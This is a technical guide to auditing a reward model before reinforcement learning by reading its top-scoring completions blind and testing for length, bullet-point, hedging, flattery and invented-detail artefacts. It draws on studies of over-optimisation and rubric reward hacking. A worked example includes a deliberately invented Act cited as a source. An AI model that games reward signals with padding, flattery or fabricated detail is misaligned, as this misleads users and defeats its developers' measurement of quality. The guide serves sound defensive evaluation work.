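# Reading a reward model's highest-scoring completions before reinforcement learning: how to find length, bullet-point and hedging artefacts

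## What a reward model's top scores show, and why they are read before training

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to score answers instead of writing text. It takes a prompt and one answer to it (a completion) and returns a number meant to reflect the answer's quality. Developers use that score to train a second language model, the policy. The policy writes completions, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. The policy therefore learns to produce whatever the reward model consistently overrates. To catch such errors early, some developers sample completions from the policy before reinforcement learning starts and read the highest-scoring ones to see whether they are good, or merely long, broken into bullet points or full of disclaimers.

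The check takes little compute because it needs no training run. Its value depends on how the reward model assigns scores and how training then uses them.

### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model learns from comparisons. A person or another AI system sees two completions for the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices. They then take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, with a layer that gives one number. Finally, they adjust the whole network until the picked completion tends to get the higher number.

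The link between numbers and choices is usually a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(a) for the score of completion a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. For example, if completion a scores 2.0 and completion b scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 people in 100 would pick a. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if the annotator picked a and 1.70 if the annotator picked b. In the second case, the next update pulls the two scores towards each other.

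The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction at 82% and the penalty unchanged. The two completions in a pair always answer the same prompt, so the training data don't determine how scores for one prompt should compare with scores for another. A completion that scores 5 on a cookery question need not be better than one that scores 1 on a legal question. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a LessWrong post by Logan Riggs with Jannik Brinkmann, gives an example from a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, "I don't know" scored −7.19. That score is meaningful only in comparison with other answers to the prompt, and the correct answer scored higher. Anyone reading top completions therefore has to ask why each one scored higher than the other answers to the same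 prompt. A single list of the highest scores across all prompts would partly reflect which prompts tend to get high scores.

### What reinforcement learning does with the score

Training usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved. In the exact solution to this problem, which *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work, the new probability of a completion is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β).

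The exponential can make a rare behaviour common if the reward model scores it highly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting policy pads one answer in twenty, and that the reward model scores padded answers 1.5 higher than plain ones. With β at 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of padding by e³, about 20, so about half the answers are padded. With β at 0.25, the factor is e⁶, about 400, and more than 95 answers in 100 are padded. Real training only approximates this solution, but it pushes in the same direction.

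The example also gives a reason to read completions before training and not just after. At the start, the policy still writes both padded and plain answers, so a reader can compare them and see what raised the score. Once nearly every answer is padded, the samples have too few plain ones for that comparison.

Padding of this sort is an artefact, meaning a feature that raises the score even though careful readers don't think it improves the answer. Identifying an artefact requires showing both that it raises the score and that it doesn't benefit the reader. Riggs's post gives two clear examples, neither of which would help someone asking for a capital city. Wrapping the sentence "France's capital is Paris." in "Thank you. No problem!" raised its score, and so, in another test, did telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong.

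Artefacts can come from regularities in the comparison data. The same reward model gave low scores to web addresses, and a commenter under the post counted how often they appeared in the training split of the public dataset behind it. The string "https://" appeared only in the rejected completion in 940 pairs, and only in the preferred one in 199. A model trained on such data can reduce its loss by scoring every address lower, including the useful ones. The commenter also cautioned that hand-made test sentences are unlike what a policy would write, and may show only that the reward model is unreliable on odd text. This objection applies less to completions sampled from the policy, which is one advantage of reading them.

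### Over-optimisation, and the experiment that measured it

The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for answer quality. Raising the score improves the answers up to a point, and training past that point is over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation strictly, as the regime in which more proxy reward means less true reward. It treats this as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

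Observing this is expensive because people have to judge true quality repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided that expense by replacing the human judges with an existing reward model of 6 billion parameters and treating its scores as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of completions, marking the higher-scoring completion in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using reinforcement learning in some runs and best-of-n selection (sampling n completions and keeping the one with the highest score) in others, and tracked the proxy and gold scores throughout.

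The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, reached a peak, and fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. (This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty coefficient above.) Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the gain wears away. For best-of-n the curve was a parabola, d(α − βd). The team proposed the parabola from data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, where it held up, so this was a real prediction and not only a fit.

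Larger proxies and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. At a given distance, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

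They also worked out what pure noise would do. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, then selecting hard on the proxy selects for quality and noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, a completion that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. The true score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Since the gold score in the experiment did fall, either the noise did not meet these assumptions or the proxies had errors that optimisation could find. A reader has some hope of spotting errors that come with a recognisable feature of the text.

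The experiment is four years old and used models from the GPT-3 generation, so its constants are of historical interest. The rise and fall it found in the gold score has held up better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* still describes the experiment as the closest forerunner of its own work, and cites a 2024 study that found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A more serious limitation is that the gold model was itself a reward model, so a fault it shared with its proxies would not have shown up as a fall in the gold score. If both gave extra credit for length, for example, longer answers would have counted as better.

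Ordinary projects have no gold model. Their developers see the proxy score rise whether a run is good or bad. Human readers are their closest substitute for the gold score, and readers can also explain what is wrong with a completion.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is weak reassurance

Developers usually test a reward model before using it by counting how often it gives the preferred completion the higher score in pairs left out of training. Most of these pairs contain ordinary completions, and few contain two that both score near the top of the range. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such high-scoring pairs make up 1% of the test set, and that the reward model is right on 75% of the other pairs but only 50% of these. Its overall accuracy is 74.75%, a quarter of a point lower than if it did equally well on both groups. No one would notice that difference, even though training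 will move the policy towards the high-scoring completions, where the reward model's choices are no better than chance.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward models were well calibrated on text like the training data, meaning that the predicted probabilities matched how often people made each choice. But they found "significant failures of robustness" as reinforcement learning pushed towards much higher scores. They took this as a reason to collect new comparisons during training, so that the reward model also learns from what the policy now writes.

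Loss on held-out data may well help in choosing between two reward models. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same held-out loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their sizes, and their results weakly supported this. But held-out loss doesn't show which feature the chosen model rewards too much.

*Chasing the Tail* states the argument about the top of the range mathematically. Zhang and colleagues use a function that maps each completion's true quality to its proxy score, and ask how errors in different parts of that function hurt the trained policy. They assume that true quality and proxy scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the starting policy. The distance the policy travels then depends only on β, not on where the errors lie. Its final quality is a weighted average of the completions' true quality, in which a completion with proxy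 score u gets a weight proportional to e^(u/β).

At β = 1, where optimization is light, the top tenth of the score range carries about 15% of that weight. At β = 0.1, the top tenth carries about 63% and the entire bottom half less than 1%. A reward model could therefore rank the worse half of all completions in random order and hardly affect a policy trained this hard.

Zhang and colleagues computed the effects of several patterns of proxy error. When the proxy reverses the order of the best completions, the policy looks acceptable while it stays close to its starting point, but its win rate collapses as it moves away, much like the gold score in the 2022 experiment. When the proxy ranks only the top 10% correctly and gets the rest wrong, the win rate quickly approaches the best attainable.

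This theory assumes that the proxy score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers must get equal scores. Artefacts violate this assumption, as when an answer with bullet points scores higher than an equally good one without them. The theory therefore models misranked quality and does not describe the effects of length or formatting themselves. The heavy weight on high scores still applies, because it comes from the exponential in the training solution, regardless of what causes the errors.

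Their experiments used rubrics as the reward instead of a network trained on pairs. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria, and a smaller model checked each completion against it. The score was the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-4.1 was also the final judge of quality, so, as with the gold model, a single source defined what counted as good. On 1,000 prompts, the first version of the rubrics matched the judge's choice for 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weaker model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger model.

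That second figure is not necessarily worse than guessing, because the team counted every tie as an error and checklists easily produce ties when both answers are good. Some of the gap may also arise only because two strong answers are harder to tell apart. The result is more convincing because training improved when the rubrics were better at judging strong answers. The team refined the rubrics by repeatedly comparing two strong answers and writing down what distinguished them. After four rounds, agreement reached 49.2% on the strong pairs, against 68.9% on the weak ones. In training on medical prompts, the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent was 21.7% with the first rubrics and 31.4% with the refined ones. In longer runs, performance peaked early and then declined rapidly with the first rubrics, but held up for much longer with rubrics refined on strong and varied answers.

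Accuracy and outcome do not match perfectly. Those varied answers gave the best win rates, yet their agreement on strong pairs (47.9%) was slightly lower than that of the less varied set. The gap is about one point on 1,000 prompts and may be chance. Rubrics do not end the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 12,956 rubric items and finds that 90.2% of the weight goes to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid. Over training, answers satisfied more of the first kind (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly less of the second (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). A policy can earn reward on the first kind by adding content, whether or not the answer improves.

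### The practice as people describe it

These are reasons to read the highest-scoring completions closely, but they do not show that a reader will find what is wrong, and there is little public evidence on whether readers do.

A comment under *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes the method most plainly. Riggs and Brinkmann had used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features, to find out what their reward model responded to. The commenter asked whether this beat a much simpler method, in which a person reads scored examples and notices, for instance, that the high-scoring ones are longer or say "thank you" more often. The person then makes an answer artificially longer, or adds a "thank you", to see whether the score goes up without good reason, and uses what they learn to improve the training data.

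According to the commenter, people at AI laboratories "definitely do" look for spurious features this way and have found very strong ones, including answer length. A later comment is more cautious, presenting this as the writer's understanding of what laboratories do. In reply, Riggs defended the autoencoders as useful for generating hypotheses and isolating an effect, and did not dispute the account of the simpler method. This is one informed person's remark on a forum, and the commenter names no laboratory and gives no figures for how often the reading finds or misses a fault. Firmer evidence about the artefacts comes from researchers who measured reward models' biases directly.

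OpenAI's *where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, is a rare first-hand account from a developer of a fault discovered late. It traces a surplus of goblins and gremlins in the company's models' answers to a reward signal that favoured words for creatures. Reading top-scoring completions beforehand might have caught the problem, since creature words are easier to notice than slight padding, but that is a guess. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause. Employees who tested that model in Codex, the company's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately.

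## Choosing which completions to score and read

An auditor has to decide which prompts to use, which model should answer them, how many answers to sample and which of those to read. A poor decision on any of these can hide an artefact or suggest one that doesn't exist.

### Prompts that resemble the training prompts

The prompts used in reinforcement learning determine which of the reward model's faults affect the policy. In *Lecture 2* of his online course on training language models from feedback, Lambert gives 10,000 to 100,000 prompts as an example budget for this stage. Before training, developers can set aside a few hundred of these prompts at random and audit the reward model on them.

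The audit prompts should also not appear in the comparisons that trained the reward model. Training has already pulled the scores on those pairs towards the annotators' choices, so the reward model will probably look better there than on new prompts. For the benchmark *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of the 1,865 prompts from unseen questions by real users, and checked the whole set for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the older RewardBench. That drop doesn't measure the effect of new prompts alone, because a reward model also has to find one correct answer among four instead of two.

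The auditor then labels the prompts by type. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to search for faults in a leading open reward model. They searched 20 topics separately, including Python debugging, medical advice and workplace emails, because a reward model may favour a feature on only one kind of request, as theirs did with lists on how-to questions. They found candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics. They used synthetic prompts because they struggled to get coherent, non-toxic groups out of public chat logs, and they concede that real users may ask different things. Developers who already have the training prompts can avoid this problem by sorting those. Five or six broad types are probably enough, because each extra type adds a good deal of reading.

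### Completions from the policy itself

Public preference datasets come with answers by many models, and scoring those would be cheaper than sampling new ones. But the policy learns from its own answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out what follows from this for policy-gradient methods, the usual way of doing reinforcement learning on language models. In their simplified setting, the push that a completion gives to its own probability is proportional to

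(its current probability) × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose the policy ends one answer in 1,000 with an odd sign-off that scores 2 points above average, and pads one answer in 20 for a gain of 0.5 points. Multiplying frequency by gain gives 0.002 for the sign-off and 0.025 for padding, so training initially reinforces padding about twelve times as strongly. Training generally doesn't reinforce completions that score below average, which is a reason to concentrate on the high scorers.

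Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable completions barely change the trained policy. The proof covers a single prompt and a simple kind of policy. The probability threshold below which the result holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so I would not rely on the result for a long run.

 

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports training language models as judges on answers from different sources. Every judge improved on validation data similar to its training data, but the judges trained on other models' answers did not improve results on the downstream tasks. Malik and colleagues found that results can fall significantly when the reward model and the policy are built from different base models, even if the reward model does well on their benchmark. An audit therefore applies to one reward model paired with one policy, and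 developers have reason to repeat it when the policy changes.

By contrast, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward calibrated on answers from four other models gave probabilities close to the true accuracy of a fifth model's answers throughout training, over 25,600 samples per run. The average reward never rose above the true accuracy, and answers grew longer without receiving higher rewards. However, the questions had an answer key, and style can affect scores more when there is no key.

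Wang and colleagues sampled from six open models because they wanted to find any fault in the reward model, including faults a given policy might never exploit. They found that the reward model gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words, which appeared in none of the ordinary samples they checked. Someone reading top completions would almost certainly miss this preference, since the method is generally poor at finding rare features, but a policy would also seldom write text spaced that way.

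Sampling should use the same checkpoint, system prompt, temperature and length limit as the planned training run. Temperature controls how varied the samples are, and Lambert suggests 0.7 to 1.0 for picking the best of several. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens (word pieces) and discarded unfinished ones. In an audit, combining that rule with a low limit would remove the longest answers, which a reader most needs to check for padding.

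### The top completion for each prompt

The auditor scores n completions for each prompt and reads the highest-scoring one. Lambert recommends 10 to 30 or more per prompt for rejection sampling, which selects completions the same way and then fine-tunes the model on them. Using fewer completions makes the selection noisy.

Ranking all the completions together is misleading because scores can differ more between prompts than between answers to the same prompt. Suppose that sixteen answers to prompt A score between 7 and 9, and sixteen answers to prompt B score between 1 and 3. The top sixteen are then all the answers to A, good and bad. If bullet points raise an answer to B from 1 to 3, a reader of the top sixteen won't see it. And if A is a request for step-by-step instructions, the top sixteen will be full of bullet points whether or not bullet points raise the score.

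Lambert shows the same effect in a table of five prompts with four completions each. Selecting the five highest scores overall takes two completions from one prompt and none from another, and he warns that this method can favour easy prompts.

These gaps between prompts are expected, because the reward model learns only from comparisons within a prompt. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero, but shifting the whole model doesn't change the distance between A and B. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives each prompt its own average score and shows that two answers to different prompts then differ more, on average, than two answers to the same prompt. It recommends that annotators also compare answers across prompts, which would help to put the scores on one scale. A pooled list would still favour the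 prompts that the policy answers well.

The gaps between prompts also have no effect on the ideal outcome of training, which depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. In the formula with e^(score/β), adding 6 to the score of every answer to A multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which cancels because the probabilities for A must sum to 1. Readers who want to start with the most suspicious prompts can sort them by the difference between each prompt's top and median scores.

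### The completion to read beside it

If 60% of the top-scoring completions contain bullet points, the reward model may favour bullet points, or the policy may write them 60% of the time anyway. To tell which, a reader needs to compare each top-scoring completion with another completion for the same prompt.

The median completion is a better choice than the lowest-scoring one to read beside the highest-scoring completion, since it is usually a competent answer that the reward model scored lower. The lowest-scoring completion gives the starkest contrast, but it may be a refusal or a garbled answer, and then the reader learns only that the reward model can recognise a bad answer.

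A random completion is better for counting how often a feature occurs, and it should be a fresh sample, not one left over after the highest-scoring completion is picked. In an extreme case, 5% of the policy's answers have a feature, and any answer with it outscores every answer without it. The highest-scoring of 16 completions then has the feature whenever at least one of the 16 does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. Removing the highest scorers leaves the feature in 1.6% of the other completions. A reader who used those completions for comparison would think the feature was about a third as common as it is, and would overstate how strongly the reward model selects for it.

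Wang and colleagues added an artificial preference, such as one for section headers, to a reward model and checked whether a language model reading the scored samples would suggest it. The language model did so most often when a fair share of the samples had the feature and a fair share didn't. This is some evidence that such a mix helps, but they ran only ten trials per condition and didn't test human readers.

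### Best-of-n as a mild rehearsal of training

Picking the top completion shifts the output towards text the reward model scores highly, as reinforcement learning does, but without changing the policy. KL divergence roughly measures this shift. For an old policy p and a new policy q, it is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over completions y sampled from q, in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the share of padded answers rises from 5% to 50% and nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.95), or about 0.83 nats.

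For best-of-n there is a short formula. Let u be the share of the policy's completions that a given completion outscores. Picking the top of n multiplies the probability of a completion at position u by n × u^(n−1), which is n at the very top and close to zero near the bottom. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winners gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL in nats | Chance that the top completion outscores a fresh one | Share of top completions with a 5% feature that always wins |
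|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 80% | 19% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% | 56% |
| 32 | 2.5 | 97% | 81% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, although much of the literature treats it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most always pick the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely completion. With n = 16 and no completion more likely than one in 100,000, the error is below 0.005 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word, but can be far off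 for one-word answers.

Reinforcement learning usually reaches a higher KL than best-of-n. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) ran a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on a sentiment task with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12, also measured over whole completions. By the formula, best-of-n would need n to be about 54 to reach 3 nats and about 440,000 to reach 12. Gao and colleagues reached only about 10 nats with n = 60,000. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert reads their charts as showing roughly ten times more KL in the reinforcement-learning runs.

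Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL, because a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score, so these figures don't mean that training applies ten times the pressure. The two methods looked more alike when the team compared them at equal proxy scores. Developers can also use scores for comparison, by recording the average score of the top completions before training and watching for the point where the policy's own average passes it. Beyond that point, the policy's completions typically score higher than those the auditors read.

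Best-of-n is also milder than reinforcement learning because it can multiply a completion's probability by at most n, while repeated training updates have no such limit. An n of 16 or 32 is a reasonable start. For features that a program can count, such as length or bullet points, the auditor can split 32 completions into eight groups of four and compare each group's winner with the overall winner. A feature that becomes more common as n grows deserves a closer look.

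### How many to read

If a feature occurs in a fraction p of top completions, the chance of seeing it at least once in m of them is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For a feature in 5% of them, the chance after reading 50 is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. For a 95% chance, a reader needs to read 29 completions if the feature occurs in 10% of top completions, 59 if it occurs in 5% and 149 if it occurs in 2%.

A reader who finds no cases of an artefact in 50 completions can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 5.8%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Dividing 3 by the number of completions read gives nearly the same bound, which here is 6%.

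These calculations assume the reader notices the feature every time. If they notice it half the time, the 92% falls to 72%. A single case may also not be enough to make the reader suspicious. If a feature occurs in 5% of completions, the chance of seeing it at least three times is 46% in 50 readings and 88% in 100, which is a good reason to read 100.

The readings must also be independent. A reader learns much less from ten completions for each of five prompts than from one completion for each of 50, and near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem.

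When each top completion is paired with a comparison completion, only pairs in which exactly one of the two has the feature are informative. Suppose that among 50 pairs the feature appears only in the top completion 14 times and only in the comparison 4 times. If the feature had no connection with the score, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would occur 42% of the time, so that result would be unremarkable. Even a 14 to 4 split shows only that the feature and the score are correlated, since answers with bullet points may also have better content.

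Splitting fifty readings evenly across five prompt types leaves ten for each. Ten readings have only a 40% chance of including a feature that appears in 5% of that type's top completions, and if none of the ten contain it, the upper bound on its rate is 26%. But an artefact confined to one type can be common there. If how-to questions are a fifth of the prompts, a feature that appears in a quarter of their top completions and nowhere else appears in 5% of all top completions. Ten how-to readings have a 94% chance of including it, and grouping the readings by type shows where it occurs.

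Reading 59 top completions for each of six prompt types, plus one comparison text per completion, takes about 24 hours at two minutes for each of the 708 texts. A faster plan is to read ten pairs per type first, then read more wherever something looks odd and in the types that make up most of the training prompts.

Checking more prompt types also produces more false alarms. An auditor who checks one feature in 20 types and counts any result with p < 0.05 as a finding should expect about one finding even if the reward model has no bias. Wang and colleagues required stronger evidence as the number of candidates grew, then tested the candidates that passed on prompts not used in the search. An auditor can also leave some prompts of each type unread until there is a specific suspicion to test.

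## Reading the completions and recording what is found

Readers now have a top completion and a comparison completion for each prompt. If they know which one scored higher, they may explain the scores instead of judging the answers. They may see extra length in the top completion as thoroughness, or as padding if they are looking for artefacts. They should therefore judge the answers before they see the scores.

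### Reading blind

A short script can put the two completions side by side, pick at random which goes on the left, and leave out the scores. The random order keeps readers from learning which side the higher-scoring one is on. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a similar layout for comparing AI answers with answers from a real platform. Its 100 annotators saw each pair in random order, without vote counts, timestamps or authors' names.

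Hiding the score from readers guards against their deferring to it. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested a similar effect in language models by telling them that most people preferred the worse of two answers. Of the verdicts that were right without this statement, 9% became wrong for the least affected model and 44% for the most affected. People may respond differently, but a reward model's score is the same kind of hint.

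The reader first decides whether each completion is correct and whether it would help the person who asked. This means looking up facts, running code and redoing sums, since a fluent wrong answer can persuade anyone who doesn't check. The reader assesses style afterwards because it can influence this judgement, and blinding doesn't hide it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66% of annotators' preference for the better outputs, measured above chance, was associated with length. *JudgmentBench* cautions that this need not be bias, because the better outputs also tended to be longer.

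The reader then records which completion they would rather receive, and how strongly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first said "much better" and 59% when they had first said "slightly better". The reader can therefore treat a slight preference as close to a tie.

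The reader next notes surface features and highlights the exact words. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, required its annotators to mark problem passages in this way. A second reader can check a highlighted sentence more easily than a one-word note such as "padded".

Before seeing the scores, the reader also guesses which completion scored higher. If the guesses are right in 42 of 50 pairs, but the reader preferred the higher-scoring one in only 28, the reader has learned to recognise something other than usefulness that the reward model scores highly. The later verdicts were then no longer fully blind, so a new reader should repeat some of them.

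After seeing the scores, the reader can add comments but does not change the verdict. The pairs most worth rereading first are those in which the reader judged the highest-scoring completion to be the worse answer.

### Open notes first, fixed codes second

For about the first twenty pairs, the reader writes free notes on anything that stands out, because a fixed list would limit the reader to what is already on it. The search by Wang and colleagues began in the same open way. A language model described what tended to appear in higher-scoring answers, and a second step grouped some 250 descriptions by meaning and kept one from each group. The team didn't tell the model that the search was for reward-model biases, because they thought it would then propose the well-known ones. Their finding about triple spaces, which nobody would have listed beforehand, started with a typo in one sampled answer.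 The search moved from spelling errors to repeated words, and then to extra spacing.

A note can also describe a habit too narrowly. In answers about made-up events, Wang and colleagues found a possible preference for quotations attributed to an official without a citation. They then tested a broader description that covered any plausible invented detail. Adding such detail raised the score by about 2.5 points on average, but a language-model judge preferred the version with it only 16% of the time. When grouping notes, the reader should check whether several describe one wider habit.

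The reader then turns each group into a code, with a definition that two people can apply in the same way. Published examples and definitions help. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of wordy, list-formatted and flattering answers to one question about exercise. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) separates length from verbosity, which it defines as unnecessary detail or repetition, so a long answer with neither gets no mark for padding. The sheet below covers the common artefacts, and the reader adds any others recorded in the open notes.

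| Code | Mark it when | Would the answer be worse without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Padding and repetition | A sentence repeats the question or an earlier point, or adds nothing the user could use | Delete the sentence. Does the user lose anything? |
| Lists and headers | The answer has a heading, or two or more bulleted or numbered items | Would ordinary sentences be as easy to follow? |
| Bold text | Any words outside a heading are bold | Would the user have trouble finding the main point? |
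| Disclaimers and hedges | A phrase weakens a claim, or sends the user to another source of advice | Is the doubt real, and could it change what the user does? |
| Stock openers and closers | The first or last phrase would fit almost any prompt | Does the phrase tell the user anything? |
| Flattery | The answer praises the user's view, or agrees with it without giving a reason | Would the user miss any information? |
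| Invented detail | The reader checks a name, figure, quotation, source or claimed action and cannot confirm it | Does the main answer stand without it? |

Some phrases fit two codes, so the readers need to agree on rules for them before they start counting. For example, "Great question!" counts as a stock opener because it would suit any prompt, while "You're right to distrust modern art" counts as flattery.

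The third column is there because formatting often helps. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, Lambert shows how one model answered "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" before and after preference tuning. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of prose, and the later one gives similar information with numbered points, bold labels and separate parts on applications and challenges. A reader would mark the lists, headers and bold in the later answer, then consider whether each one helps. The five numbered points don't form a sequence, so the numbers could go. The label "Applications" helps someone who wants only that part, so it could stay. Counting all formatting as a fault would ignore what Lambert argues, that style is part of what people value in an answer.

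### Agreement between two readers

A second reader codes the same completions without seeing the first reader's marks. The share of matching marks can mislead, because two readers who seldom use a code will agree on most completions by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of completions on which the readers agree and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses the code. Suppose each reader marks hedging in 30 of 100 completions, and 20 of these are the same. They agree on those 20 and on the 60 that neither marked, so p_o is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.58. Kappa is then 0.22/0.42, about 0.52, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

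Kappa values between 0.41 and 0.60 are moderate on a common scale, and judgements of overall quality often fall in that range. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.41. Agreement on codes for visible features should be much higher. If two readers can't agree on which completions contain a list, the definition needs rewriting, and they should test the new version on completions they haven't yet coded.

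Kappa is a poor measure of agreement when nearly every completion gets the same mark. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, yet kappa was 0, because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. *SpecEval* (2025) explains its low kappa values the same way, since most of the responses its raters judged were compliant. For a rare code such as invented detail, the two readers can instead go through every case that either of them marked.

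### One prompt, read through

Suppose a user is following a British recipe and asks how many millilitres are in a pint of milk. The table shows four completions in the random order the reader saw them, with the notes the reader made before seeing the scores. Everything in the table is invented, including the scores in the last column.

| | Completion | Reader's notes | Score, revealed last |
|---|---|---|---|
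| P | 568 ml. A US pint is only 473 ml, so check which one your jug shows. | Correct and useful. No codes. The US figure could prevent a mistake. | 3.2 |
| Q | Great question! Here's the breakdown: • **British pint:** 568 ml • **US pint:** 473 ml • **Your recipe:** 568 ml. Measurements may vary. Hope this helps! | Correct, but no more useful than P. Stock opener and closer, list, bold, repetition, hedge. Nothing lost without them. The doubt isn't real, because the pint has a fixed size. | 4.6 |
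| R | A pint is 473 ml. | Wrong for this user, who needs the British pint. No codes. | −0.8 |
| S | A British pint is 568 ml, the size set by the Dairy Measures Act of 1911. | Right figure. Invented detail: a search finds no such Act. Better without it. | 3.9 |

The reader ranks P first, slightly ahead of Q, then S, with R far behind, and correctly guesses that the reward model scored Q highest. The model put the wrong answer last, as it should, but scored both Q and S above P.

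After the reveal, the reader might add: "Q beat P with the same facts. The reason may be the list, bold, opener, closer, repetition or hedge. S beat P despite a false source and no warning about the jug." Q and P differ in at least six ways, and the reader can't tell from one prompt which differences raised the score. In a real audit, the reader would usually see only Q and one comparison completion, and would look for the same features in completions for other prompts.

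### Fifty prompts, counted

Suppose the reader checks the completions for 50 prompts and finds bullet points in 41 of the highest-scoring completions and 27 of the comparison completions.

| | Comparison has bullets | Comparison has no bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Top completion has bullets | 23 | 18 |
| Top completion has no bullets | 4 | 5 |

Only the 22 prompts where the two completions differ carry evidence, and they split 18 to 4. McNemar's test asks how surprising that split would be if bullets had no connection with the score. Each of the 22 prompts would then be like a fair coin toss. The chance of 4 or fewer heads is

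(1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 2²² ≈ 0.0022,

and doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided split the other way, gives a p-value of about 0.004. Zhou and colleagues use an approximate version, (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two unequal counts. Here it gives 7.7, or a p-value of about 0.006. The exact version is safer with so few prompts. If the reader tested all seven codes on the sheet, multiplying the exact value by seven gives a cautious 0.03, so bullets would still stand out.

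The result is still only a correlation, and answers with bullets may also be fuller or longer. Bharadwaj and colleagues avoid relying on correlations for this reason. People may also like lists. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the training data of the reward models the team studied, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured.

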